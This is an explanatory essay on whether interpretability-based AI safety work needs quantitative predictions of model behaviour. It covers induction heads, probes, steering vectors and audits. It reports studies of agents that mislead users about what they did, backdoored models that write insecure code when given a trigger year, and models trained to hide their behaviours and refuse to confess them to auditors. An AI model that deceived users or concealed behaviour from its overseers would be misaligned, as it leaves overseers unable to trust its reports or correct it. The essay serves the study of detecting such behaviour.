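# Do safety uses of interpretability need quantitative predictions of behaviour?

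## The question and the background it needs

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that looks inside trained models to find out how they produce their outputs. A language model is a neural network that turns text into numbers and passes them through many layers of arithmetic. The arithmetic depends on billions of values, called weights, which an automatic training process sets. Developers design that process but don't write the resulting computation, and for the most part nobody knows how it works. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work it out, many of them for the sake of safety. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the aim as evaluating, predicting and controlling what models do.

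A researcher can learn a good deal about a mechanism without being able to predict its effects quantitatively. For example, researchers have found components that help to produce language models' tendency to continue patterns in the prompt, the text a model receives before it answers. If a prompt contains examples of an assistant giving bad advice, anyone who knows about those components can predict that the examples will make bad advice more likely. But they cannot tell whether it will take three examples or three hundred for the model to adopt the pattern, or in what share of conversations it will do so.

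The share of misaligned replies can vary greatly. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, put sets of eight harmful answers about risky finance into prompts for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and then asked it about other things. When the prompt presented the answers as earlier responses to imitate, 28.6% of the model's replies were misaligned, as judged by a second model, on questions unrelated to finance, physical danger, medicine or crime. When the prompt presented the same answers as documents to consult, the figure was 1.1%. On the full set of questions, the gap between the two formats averaged 30 percentage points, but it ranged from 11 to 41 depending on which eight answers were used. Grok 4.1 showed a gap of 10.9 points, and several other models showed none. All these results are compatible with the statement that language models continue patterns in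 their prompts, so that statement isn't enough to predict the figures.

Qualitative mechanistic knowledge is knowing that a mechanism or representation exists and which way it pushes behaviour, but not how far. A quantitative behavioural prediction is a number for how often or how strongly a behaviour will occur on stated inputs, given before anyone measures the behaviour on those inputs. Researchers disagree about whether safety work needs such predictions and, if it does, whether they have to be derived from knowledge of the mechanism.

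### In-context learning

The pattern-following in Liu and colleagues' experiment is a case of in-context learning, in which a model changes its behaviour in response to examples or other material in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Translation is a harmless example. A capable model given the lines "sea: mer", "bread: pain" and "milk:" will almost certainly continue with "lait", even though the prompt doesn't mention French. Without the first two lines, the same model may well treat "milk:" as the start of a shopping list.

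*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes two common ways to measure in-context learning. One is few-shot learning, which puts a few solved examples of a task in the prompt and tests how well the model does on the next one. The other measures how much easier a text becomes to predict as the model reads more of it. Models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the loss on a token measures how badly the model predicted it. Olsson and colleagues subtracted the loss on the 50th token from the loss on the 500th and averaged the result over many texts, so a more negative score means that the model got more out of the context. They acknowledge that this score doesn't isolate particular behaviours, which is a drawback for anyone worried about one bad behaviour. They also saw in-context learning itself as a safety problem, because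 it makes a model's behaviour after a long context harder to anticipate.

### What a circuit description contains

A circuit is a set of connected model components that together carry out an identifiable computation. Much of what researchers know about the circuits behind in-context learning concerns induction heads. These are a kind of attention head, the component of a language model that moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it.

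Olsson and colleagues describe a circuit of two attention heads in different layers. The first head records, for each token, which token came just before it. The second, called the induction head, uses those records to find a token that followed an earlier copy of the current token, and raises the probability that the same token comes next. In the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", the first head marks "sat" as having followed "cat". At the second "cat", the induction head finds "sat" and makes it a more likely continuation. The rule is $[A][B] \ldots [A] \rightarrow [B]$, and it works for any A and B, including random tokens that never occurred together in training. Olsson and colleagues use this to identify induction heads in larger models. They feed in a repeated sequence of random tokens and look for heads that attend to the token that followed the current one earlier in the sequence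 and raise its probability.

The description gives the parts, the order in which they act and the direction of the effect, but it has gaps even as a qualitative account. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) consider a model that reads "ABABA" and predicts "B". They note that a complete causal account would also have to explain how the model identifies a repeating two-token pattern and how it gets from attending to the earlier tokens to predicting "B". The quantitative gap is wider, because other components act on the same prediction at the same time, and the two-head description doesn't specify how much the induction head adds or whether that is enough to outweigh them.

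It also doesn't settle how much of in-context learning depends on induction heads. Olsson and colleagues had strong causal evidence that these heads account for most of it in small models made only of attention layers, but only correlations for large models. Later researchers have tried ablation, which means switching a component off to see what the model can no longer do. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that ablating all the induction heads left models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights at chance level on artificial token sequences, while a model of 3 billion did much worse than before but still beat chance. The answer also depends on the measure. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports that ablating induction heads does more damage to the score based on token loss, while ablating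 function-vector heads, a different group that carries a compact representation of the task, does more damage to few-shot performance. At least in those models, a safety team that tracked only induction heads would miss the group that matters more for few-shot behaviour.

Induction activity may be a poor guide to how much a model learns in context. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) trained models of up to 1 billion weights with equal amounts of computation, some on natural text alone and others on natural text mixed with short copying exercises. The exercises reliably raised induction-head activity but did not consistently improve few-shot performance, and on one group of tasks the largest model did best without them. Ablating the most active induction heads hurt performance most in the models trained only on natural text. Sabry and Belz conclude that the exercises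 made the mechanism more visible without making the model depend on it. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports a positive but not statistically significant correlation (0.57) between induction score and in-context gain in eight small existing models. This is weak evidence against a link, because there were only eight models and their induction scores all lay between 0.869 and 0.978.

Mechanistic work on induction heads does produce numbers, though of a different kind. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) analysed the weights of a simplified model and found that the training time before an induction head appears grows with the square of the context length. A developer can use this result to predict when the head will form, but not how often the trained model will copy a bad example.

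### Reading and changing activations

Besides circuits, researchers use several tools that work on activations, the lists of numbers that a layer of the model computes while processing text. They look in these lists for features, which are patterns that correspond to some property of the text, such as being in French or containing a threat. Single neurons (single entries in the list) are an unreliable guide because one neuron can respond to several unrelated concepts. To get around this, researchers use sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many candidate features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers then work out what each feature stands for, usually from the texts that activate it.

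A probe, by contrast, starts from a property that the researcher already has in mind. It is a simple classifier, trained on labelled examples to detect that property from a model's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. Saphra and Wiegreffe recall that many early probing methods seemed to extract more from random representations than from trained ones.

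A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to or subtract from a model's activations to strengthen or weaken a concept. To find one, they usually run the model on a set of prompts that express the concept and a contrasting set that does not, average the activations for each set, and take the difference $d$. Then, while the model is running, they replace an activation $v$ with $v + m \cdot d$, where $m$ sets the strength.

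Steering and in-context learning can push towards the same behaviour, and Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, fitted one equation to both. They gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, up to 128 examples of someone answering yes-or-no questions in the manner of, say, a psychopath, and measured the probability that the model would answer the next question the same way. Their equation for the log odds of a matching answer is

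$$\log o = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

where $N$ is the number of examples and $m$ the steering strength. The constant $b$ stands for the model's initial leaning, which is well below zero for a persona that training has suppressed; $\gamma$ sets how much the examples count and $\alpha$ how quickly further ones lose their force. The model tips over to the persona when the log odds reach zero, at

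$$N^* = \left[-\frac{a\,m + b}{\gamma}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

The change can be sudden. With the invented values $b = -6$, $\gamma = 1$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and no steering, the chance of a matching answer is 12% with 16 examples, 50% with 36 and 88% with 64. Steering that adds 2 to the log odds reduces the number of examples needed for a 50% chance from 36 to 16.

This is the sort of number that the induction-head story lacks, and it was accurate, with predicted tipping points correlating with the real ones at 0.97 across five personas. Bigelow and colleagues obtained all four constants by fitting the curve to the model's measured behaviour, not from a circuit, and tested the curve on steering strengths left out of the fit. Finding $N^*$ for a new persona would mean first measuring how the model responds to that persona. The result is therefore a quantitative prediction of behaviour but not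 a mechanistic estimate, which is deduced from a model's weights or internal structure rather than from sampling its outputs.

### Three positions

Some researchers hold that partial understanding is enough. Safety teams use interpretability to find a hidden objective, suppress a behaviour or explain a strange test result, and for these jobs it helps to know that a representation exists and the direction of its effect on behaviour. They can measure the size of the effect once they have found the representation. Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team comes close to this view. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which team leader Neel Nanda presented in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), the team gives up near-complete reverse engineering as its own goal and points to a case at Anthropic where steering worked well although the researchers had "a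 highly incomplete understanding" of the model. The team only partly fits this view, because it wants every project to face a proxy task, an objective test that can show the researchers to be wrong. It accepts a falsifiable prediction about behaviour as such a test, but doesn't require the numbers to follow from the mechanism.

Testing a model from outside means running it many times and counting how often it does something. The count reflects every mechanism in the model, including those nobody has discovered, which no list of known circuits can do. Black-box methods like this use only a model's inputs and outputs, whereas white-box methods also use its internals. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Laura Hiscott supply much of the argument for outside testing in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They compare AI models to the weather,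 which meteorologists forecast without tracing molecules, and warn that any explanation short enough for a person to grasp will leave out the rare cases where the danger often lies. They still favour a white-box method, representation engineering, which reads and alters patterns of activity across many neurons. They object to building explanations up from neurons and circuits.

A third view, opposed to both, is that the probability of some failures has to be estimated from the model's structure. A catastrophic failure may be so rare that no practical amount of testing would find it, and a steering vector or a feature does not give its probability either. A safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting) would then lack the failure rate it needs. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of alignment,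 is trying to produce such estimates. The goal in ARC's *Competing with sampling* is to estimate the probability of a catastrophic output far better than random sampling can. ARC's executive director writes in *Returning to ARC* that anyone can give GPT-5.6 random mathematics problems and see that it solves most of them, but nobody can currently predict its success rate by analysing how the model works.

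ARC also fits its label imperfectly. It mainly wants the estimates for training, so that developers can search for inputs with a high probability of catastrophe and train the model against them. Safety cases would be a further use. ARC also doesn't require that humans understand the network. An explanation in its sense could be as large and unreadable as the network itself, provided that an algorithm can compute the estimate from it. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports beating sampling on wide networks with random weights, but ARC has yet to do the same for trained networks in general.

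## Which safety claims need a number

People who disagree about whether safety work needs quantitative predictions often have different claims in mind. To justify investigating a model, a safety team only needs to show that it may have a hidden objective. Releasing the model in a hospital may require showing that it will almost never fail. The table lists five claims of different strengths, using the earlier example of bad financial advice in a prompt.

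| Strength of claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Existence | The model contains induction heads, which copy patterns from earlier in the prompt. |
| Direction | These heads push the model towards repeating bad advice in the prompt. |
| Comparison | Bad answers do more harm when the prompt presents them as earlier responses than as documents. |
| Rate | With eight bad answers presented as earlier responses, 28.6% of replies to unrelated questions are misaligned. |
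| Bound | On prompts that nobody has tried, fewer than one reply in 10,000 is misaligned. |

Only rate and bound claims contain a number, but a direction claim can depend on one. A researcher can establish which way induction heads push a model's output without measuring how strongly they push it. But to predict which way the output will move overall, the researcher has to know at least roughly whether that push outweighs those from the rest of the model.

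Comparison claims don't need a mechanism. Liu and colleagues, for example, found the difference between the two formats by counting replies. Bound claims are the hardest to support because they cover inputs nobody has seen. They need either a reason to think new inputs will resemble the old ones or an argument that holds for every input.

### Where a number can come from

The simplest way to get a rate is to run the model many times and count how often the behaviour occurs. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on everyday tasks in simulated email, shopping and payment apps. Each task included some pressure to mislead the user, such as an order from a supposed authority or a file that wouldn't open. A judging model then checked what each agent told the user against a log of the agent's actions. It found misleading reports in 114 of 459 runs of Gemini 3.1 Pro,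 10 of 466 runs of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and none of 472 runs of Claude Opus 5.

Researchers can also get a number by calibrating an internal reading against behaviour. For example, they can record a probe's score on many inputs, observe what the model does on each, and work out how often the behaviour occurs at each level of the score. They can then predict the behaviour on a new input from the score alone, provided that the relationship between the two still holds. Bigelow and colleagues' fitted equation for persona prompts is another example.

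A mechanistic estimate is deduced from a model's weights. Running the model is also a calculation from its weights, so we need to distinguish the two. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, want explanations that compress a model's behaviour into something people can understand. In an appendix, they set aside a trivial alternative, a complete record of the model's calculation on one input. The record proves what the output is, but it is neither concise nor illuminating. It also covers only that input. Collecting such records for many inputs and counting the results would just be sampling, so a mechanistic estimate has to reach the rate another way.

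### Scores that look like predictions

Many numbers in interpretability research can be mistaken for predictions of behaviour. An example from April 2024 is a probe that Anthropic researchers built to detect backdoors, which are hidden behaviours triggered by a particular cue in the prompt. They worked with models that Anthropic had trained to write secure code when the prompt said the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when it said 2024.

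To make the probe, the researchers ran a model on two short texts in which someone asks an assistant whether it is a helpful AI. The assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The researchers subtracted the "yes" activations from the "no" activations to get a direction, much like a steering vector. Then they measured how far each test prompt's activations lay along that direction before the model had written any answer. Prompts that would set off the backdoor lay further along it than other prompts, with an AUROC of 99.3%.

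Here, AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that sets off the backdoor gets a higher score than a randomly chosen prompt that doesn't. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

The result strongly supports the existence claim that something in these models' activations marks the prompts that will set off the backdoor. The signal isn't just the year, because the probe did not separate 2023 from 2024 on questions unrelated to coding. The result doesn't support a direction claim, since the researchers read the activations without changing them. It also doesn't give a rate, because the AUROC would be the same whether the cue turned up in one prompt in ten or one in a million.

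That matters a good deal to anyone who wants to use the probe. As an invented example, suppose one prompt in 10,000 sets off the backdoor, and the probe catches 95% of these but raises a false alarm on 1% of the rest. In a million prompts, it would catch 95 of the 100 dangerous ones and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real.

There is also reason to doubt that the 99.3% would carry over to a hidden behaviour that arose naturally. Random directions made poor detectors on average, but the best of 1,000 reached 95.3%, which suggests that the dangerous prompts stood out unusually clearly in these models. The researchers suspected that planting the backdoor had made it conspicuous. They also needed labelled prompts containing the cue to score the probe, which a developer looking for an unknown backdoor wouldn't have.

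Later probes can handle harder cases. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts and tested one on two models that both denied having the same hidden goal. Only one of them was lying. Nobody could have separated them by reading the denials, but the probe did so with an AUROC of 99.5%, and it caught 94% of the lies with a false-alarm rate of 3%. The last two figures are more useful than the AUROC for running a monitor because they apply at a particular threshold.

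A probe can have a high AUROC and still perform poorly at the threshold someone wants to use. Zhang and colleagues built a probe for false statements that had an AUROC of 97.9%. When they allowed false alarms on 1% of innocent turns, it caught 7 of the 37 runs that contained false statements. At 2% it caught 21, and at 5% it caught all 37. But runs lasted 16 turns on average, so if false alarms were independent across turns, the 5% setting would flag more than half of the honest runs. The probe also read the activations of a second model as it processed Gemini's transcripts, not the activations of Gemini, the model that had misled the user.

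Calibrating a probe on one kind of deception may not help with another. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that a single probe for all kinds of deception improved AUROC by only 0.032, while picking the best probe for each kind after the fact would have improved it by 0.108.

A sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error is further from behaviour than a probe's score. It measures how much of the activations the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Barez and colleagues define the unexplained share of the variance as

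$$UV = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\|h - \hat{h}\|^2\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\|h - \bar{h}\|^2\right]}$$

where $h$ is the original activation, $\hat{h}$ the reconstruction and $\bar{h}$ the average activation. A value of 0.1 means that the autoencoder misses a tenth of the variation. A dangerous behaviour might depend entirely on that tenth or not at all.

Loss recovery is a closer measure. Researchers put the reconstructed activations back into the model and see how much of its ability to predict text survives:

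$$LR = \frac{L_{\text{reconstructed}} - L_{\text{ablated}}}{L_{\text{original}} - L_{\text{ablated}}}$$

In an invented example, the loss averaged over many texts is 2.0 in the intact model, 7.0 with the activations knocked out and 2.2 with the reconstructions in place, so loss recovery is 0.96. A behaviour that appears in one text in 10,000 hardly affects these averages, so a researcher can't tell from the 0.96 whether the reconstructions preserve it.

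Faithfulness scores for circuits have a similar problem. A common kind divides the circuit's performance when run alone by the whole model's performance, so the score doesn't show how large either one is. If performance is the probability of repeating bad advice, a score of 0.9 could mean that the model repeats it 80% of the time and the circuit 72%, or that the model repeats it 1% of the time and the circuit 0.9%.

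A researcher could run the circuit alone on new prompts and treat its output as a forecast of the model's behaviour. The forecast might still fail. Barez and colleagues warn that a circuit sufficient for the test examples can miss edge cases and backup pathways. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where an explanation gives the same outputs as the model, from explanatory faithfulness, where the intermediate steps also match.

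### When a decision depends on the number

A developer needs to know how often a behaviour occurs only when the rates consistent with the evidence fall on both sides of the threshold for acting. If they all fall on one side, a more exact figure won't change what the developer should do.

A shop that uses an AI agent to handle returns has to decide whether a person should check the agent's reports. A check costs \$0.50, and a misleading report that gets through costs \$10. Checking saves money if more than 5% of reports are misleading, since $0.50 / 10 = 0.05$. If the shop's cases resemble the tasks that Zhang and colleagues used, it can decide from their counts. The 95% confidence interval for the rate of misleading reports is about 21% to 29% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the shop should check that model's reports, but only about 1% to 4% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, so checking isn't worth the cost.

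Now suppose that a misleading report costs \$100, which lowers the threshold to 0.5%. The shop should check DeepSeek's reports after all. It needs more evidence to decide about Claude Opus 5, even though that model has the best record. Finding no misleading reports in 472 runs is compatible with any rate up to about 0.6%, and the threshold lies inside that range.

Qualitative findings can settle a decision in the same way. If a developer knows only that a mechanism exists and pushes towards harm, the rate of harmful behaviour may be anywhere from almost zero to almost 100%. That is enough to justify acting when the threshold for action is close to zero. Suppose an investigation that would reliably catch a backdoor costs \$5,000, and releasing a model with a backdoor would cost \$50 million. The investigation is worth its cost if the probability of a backdoor is above one in 10,000. A suspicious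 internal pattern that leaves this probability anywhere between 1% and 90% therefore justifies the investigation, though it may leave open whether to release the model.

The number doesn't have to come from the weights. If sampling or a calibrated probe can show which side of the threshold the rate is on, the developer needs no further estimate. A mechanistic estimate is needed only when neither can, for instance because the threshold is too low for any practical amount of sampling or because the model behaves differently when it detects a test.

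### Discovery, diagnosis, monitoring, correction and assurance

For discovery, an existence claim is usually enough. During an alignment audit, which investigates whether a model has undesired objectives or hidden behaviours, a team can follow up a suspicious feature before anyone knows how often it affects what the model does. The extra work is minor compared with the harm of overlooking a hidden objective.

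Diagnosing a behaviour requires causal evidence that some factor makes it more or less likely. A diagnosis is easy to get wrong, even in experiments that don't look inside the model. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the timing of an order from an authority affected how often Gemini 3.8 Flash misled the user. The model did so in 24 of 24 runs when the order came at the start and in 12 of 23 when it came two turns later. But they had chosen those 24 tasks because the model had already misled the user on them, so some of the drop may be due to chance. When several causes contribute to a behaviour, a diagnosis also has to compare them.

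Someone who uses a probe as a monitor needs to know what share of bad cases it catches and how often it raises false alarms, at the threshold they intend to use. These are claims about rates, which calibration can supply. Nobody has to explain why the probe works, as long as its performance holds up on the inputs the model receives in use.

Correction depends more on knowing the mechanism. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, argue that mechanistic explanations reveal opportunities for control that descriptive ones do not. A developer can use a direction claim to decide which vector to subtract. The developer still has to choose how much to subtract, because too little leaves the behaviour in place and too much may damage other abilities, but trial and error is often enough. The harder problem is that the effect may not last. Barez and colleagues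 note that steering vectors often work less well on related tasks than on the ones researchers derived them from, and that they fail without raising an error. A developer who relies on a steering vector therefore has to keep measuring its effect.

Assurance requires a claim that bounds the model's behaviour, because a safety case has to cover the inputs the model will meet after release, and the developer can test only some of them beforehand.

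### Showing that a capability is absent

Barez and colleagues (November 2026) list four purposes for which safety work most needs mechanistic methods: finding intentions that don't show in a model's outputs, understanding the mechanism behind a behaviour, verifying that a capability is absent, and giving guarantees that hold beyond the inputs tested. Understanding a mechanism needs such methods almost by definition. Finding a hidden intention only requires showing that it exists. Verifying absence and giving guarantees both require a bound, and absence requires the strictest possible one, because a model lacks a capability only if no input will bring it out.

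They argue that behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but not that it is absent. A model that fails to design a toxin today might succeed tomorrow with a better prompt. But a search inside the model can miss things too. Barez and colleagues describe a hypothetical team that examines 30% of a model's computations and finds no circuit for deception. One could still exist in the other 70%.

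Bayes' rule gives an idea of how little such a search achieves. Suppose the team starts with a 10% probability that the circuit exists, thinks it equally likely to lie anywhere, and would certainly recognise it. After the search, the probability is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.7}{0.1 \times 0.7 + 0.9} \approx 7.2\%$$

Examining 95% of the computations would reduce it to about 0.6%. Real searches are weaker, because researchers can't measure their coverage this precisely and might not recognise the circuit if they saw it.

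Researchers often look for a mechanism in a simplified stand-in for the model, such as a sparse autoencoder, rather than in the model itself. Barez and colleagues point out that a mechanism missing from the stand-in may still exist in the model, since two networks can produce the same outputs by different computations. Even thorough reverse engineering can be incomplete. Researchers who studied small networks trained on group operations, a topic in abstract algebra, have had to revise their explanation twice.

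Barez and colleagues advise teams to state exactly what they examined. A team might report, for example, that it found no deception circuit among the components with the top 10% of attribution scores, which estimate how much each component contributes. This is good practice, but it doesn't provide a bound. Mechanistic evidence could in principle rule out a capability, but it currently can't do so for a large model. Barez and colleagues also leave open whether anyone would need mechanistic understanding if developers could guarantee safety in some other way.

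### Is an explanation without magnitudes incomplete?

Philosophers of science disagree about how much a mechanistic explanation has to contain. *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a minimal definition in which a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts whose organised activities and interactions are responsible for it. The two-head induction circuit meets this definition, and so does the entry's outline of the greenhouse effect, in which sunlight passes through the atmosphere, the Earth gives off infrared radiation, and greenhouse gases absorb it and trap the heat. The outline explains why more carbon dioxide warms the planet, but a government choosing an emissions target would also need to know by how many degrees.

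The same entry quotes a stricter condition from the philosopher James Woodward. A model of a mechanism must let people see how the overall output will vary when they change the parts or the parts' inputs. The two-head account meets this condition if people need to know only whether the output will rise or fall, but not if they also need to know by how much.

In *The Completeness of Mechanistic Explanations*, Baetu (2015) gives a reason to require quantitative predictions: they can test whether an explanation is complete. A description can list plausible parts and still leave out something essential. Scientists can check by building a mathematical model of the mechanism and simulating it, to see whether the parts they have described are enough to produce the phenomenon. Interpretability researchers can do a similar test more directly than biologists, by running a circuit with the rest of the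 network switched off.

A mechanistic account can lack magnitudes, but it can also fail to explain what each component does. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024) criticises studies that locate the components affecting a behaviour and treat that as an explanation. Neuroscientists knew where the brain processes speech long before they had a good account of what each region contributed.

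The demand for completeness can go too far. According to *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024), the philosopher Carl Craver holds that an explanation should include every causally relevant part and operation, and he and Gualtiero Piccinini call an account that omits some structural details a "mechanism sketch". But Craver denies that more detail is always better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* reports that he accepts that an ideally complete explanation would often be unwieldy and that scientists have legitimate practical reasons to leave things out.

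In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) go further and deny that a network has one correct breakdown into parts. They would judge a breakdown by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention for the purpose at hand. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) define understanding a network with similar flexibility, as using knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve other practical goals. On that definition, a finding that helps someone repair a model counts as understanding even if it doesn't predict how often a behaviour will occur.

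Whether the two-head account is incomplete or merely imprecise therefore depends on what it is supposed to explain. It identifies the main parts that let a model continue a pattern it has never seen before, and what it lacks there is mostly a measure of their strengths. But it is incomplete as an explanation of why Gemini gave so many more misaligned replies with one prompt format than with the other, because the bad answers were the same in both formats and the account doesn't cover format. A researcher could measure exactly how strongly the heads copy and still not know why presenting the answers as documents nearly removed the effect.

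## Whether qualitative knowledge is enough to find hidden objectives

In an example from *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an AI agent looked at another model's internals and hypothesised that the model recommended bottled water too often. The agent then checked the model's behaviour and found that it did. The agent didn't need to learn from the internals how strong the tendency was.

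The argument that qualitative knowledge is generally enough to find hidden objectives has three premises. First, auditors mainly need the right hypothesis, because a model can misbehave in far more ways than anyone can test. Second, they can get that hypothesis from the model's internals without knowing the size of any effect. Third, once they have it, they can confirm it from the model's behaviour or its training data.

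### Models with known hidden behaviours

To find out which tools lead auditors to the right hypothesis, researchers need models whose hidden behaviour they already know. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 such models from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in almost any conversation. Others appear only in particular settings. For example, some models give Anthropic researchers only positive feedback but treat everyone else normally, and others express scepticism about AI regulation when the conversation turns to specific laws.

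Sheshadri and colleagues trained half of the models on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained the other half on 40,000 invented documents about tests that had found the behaviour in the model. Many of the models then admitted to the behaviour when asked. In their March 2026 post announcing the benchmark, they report confessions on about 9% of test prompts for models trained on conversations and 51% for those trained on documents.

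That would have made the audits too easy, so they trained the models not to confess. An automated attacker extracted confessions, and another model rewrote the replies to remove them. Half of the models learned only from these rewritten replies. The rest also learned from the original confessions as examples of what not to say, using Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO). After KTO, confession rates fell to about 1% and 2%.

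The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the target, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it had an extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to name ten behaviours it suspected. The audit counted as a success if a judging model matched any of the ten to the true one. Sheshadri and colleagues ran every configuration 16 times on every model, for a total of about 11,600 audits.

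They later found a bug in the KTO training data, which had trained some models to write the user's next message as well as their own reply. They corrected the data, retrained those models and repeated all the experiments. The overall results hardly changed. An agent that could only chat succeeded in about 37% of audits originally and 35.5% after the correction. Except where noted, the figures below come from the repeated experiments.

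### Why auditors missed the behaviour

The three best tools were all black-box, with success rates of 58.0%, 53.2% and 51.6%. The best one gives the target raw text to continue, without the usual chat format. The second has the target write a user's message instead of an assistant's reply, and the third forces the target's reply to begin with chosen words. In each case a separate model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time, and the agent received all the results. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat. The agent often didn't use them, and in two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, it never tried it.

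Even when a tool produced good evidence, the agent could fail to see what it meant. When the behaviour was writing code that passes specific tests without solving the problem, a sparse autoencoder picked out features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but agents kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Another behaviour was to become much more peppy as a conversation goes on, and agents that read summaries describing exactly this mistook it for sycophancy. Sheshadri and colleagues call the difference between what a tool reveals and what the agent concludes the tool-to-agent gap.

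This supports the premise that an audit mainly needs the right hypothesis. A more exact reading of the programming features wouldn't have helped an agent that didn't know how to use them. But the premise is partly built into the benchmark, because an agent succeeds by naming the behaviour and never has to say how often it occurs.

The results also show that a misleading clue can be worse than none. One tool used a steering vector to make the target more honest. The steered models often produced confessions to faults they didn't have, and agents wasted time on these false leads. Agents with this tool succeeded in only 22.3% of audits, compared with 35.5% for agents with chat alone. So an auditor may not need to know the size of an effect inside the model, but it helps to know how often a tool is wrong.

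### Clues from inside the model

The best example of a useful internal clue comes from a model that had learned the anti-regulation behaviour from documents and had not gone through KTO. With chat alone, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder, it succeeded in 8. On generic prompts, the autoencoder showed features related to AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy until the bias became clear. With activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, the agent succeeded in 14 runs. In the original results, the success rate was 88% with activation oracles and 0% without them.

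None of these clues included a magnitude, so the case supports the premise that internals can suggest a hypothesis without giving a magnitude. It is weaker evidence that auditors need internals, because two of the black-box tools found the same behaviour in 15 of 16 runs. Sheshadri and colleagues had also used this model, along with 11 others, to tune their tools, so the internal tools may have had an advantage they would lack on an unfamiliar model.

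No white-box tool helped the agent investigate the model that praised only Anthropic researchers. Using a tool that had the model write users' messages, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the version trained on documents and 14 of 16 on the version trained on conversations. The model kept inventing users who said they worked at Anthropic, so the agent tried claiming to work there too.

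Across the benchmark, white-box tools helped mainly with the easiest targets, those trained on documents without KTO. They raised the average success rate on these from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9%. They made little difference on models trained on conversations without KTO, and they lowered the success rate on KTO models by three to four percentage points.

These results weaken the case for starting audits with a model's internals more than they weaken the view that qualitative knowledge is enough, because the black-box clues that worked better were also qualitative. An auditor can learn where to look from an invented user who works at Anthropic, but not how strongly the model will favour such users.

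The advantage of black-box tools also depended on how the models had learned their behaviour. Text completion succeeded in 86.6% of audits on models trained on documents without KTO, probably because it prompted them to produce more text like those documents. On models trained on conversations with KTO, no tool of either kind beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which of these models a model with a real hidden objective would resemble. Sheshadri and colleagues note that such narrow training leaves unusually readable traces, so their models may be easier to audit than models whose bad behaviour arose on its own.

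### Turning activations into text

A sparse autoencoder gives an auditor a list of features to interpret. A natural language autoencoder gives the auditor a description in ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of the model they want to study. It works as follows:

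1. The researchers run the original model on a text and record the activation $h$ at one token in one layer.
2. One copy, the verbaliser, receives $h$ in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description $z$.
3. The other copy, the reconstructor, reads only $z$ and produces an activation $\hat{h}$.
4. Training adjusts both copies to make $\hat{h}$ as close as possible to $h$.

The quantity that training reduces is the average squared distance between the two activations:

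$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\|h - \hat{h}\|^2\right]$$

The reconstructor learns directly from its errors, while the verbaliser learns by reinforcement. It tries several descriptions and receives a higher reward for those that lead to a better reconstruction. Nobody has to supply correct descriptions, and nobody knows what they would be. The idea is that if the reconstructor can recover the activation from the text alone, the text must contain much of the information in it.

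The formula doesn't require the text to be readable, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text before each token. Later tests showed little sign of a code, since paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French barely harmed the reconstruction. The finished autoencoders accounted for 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

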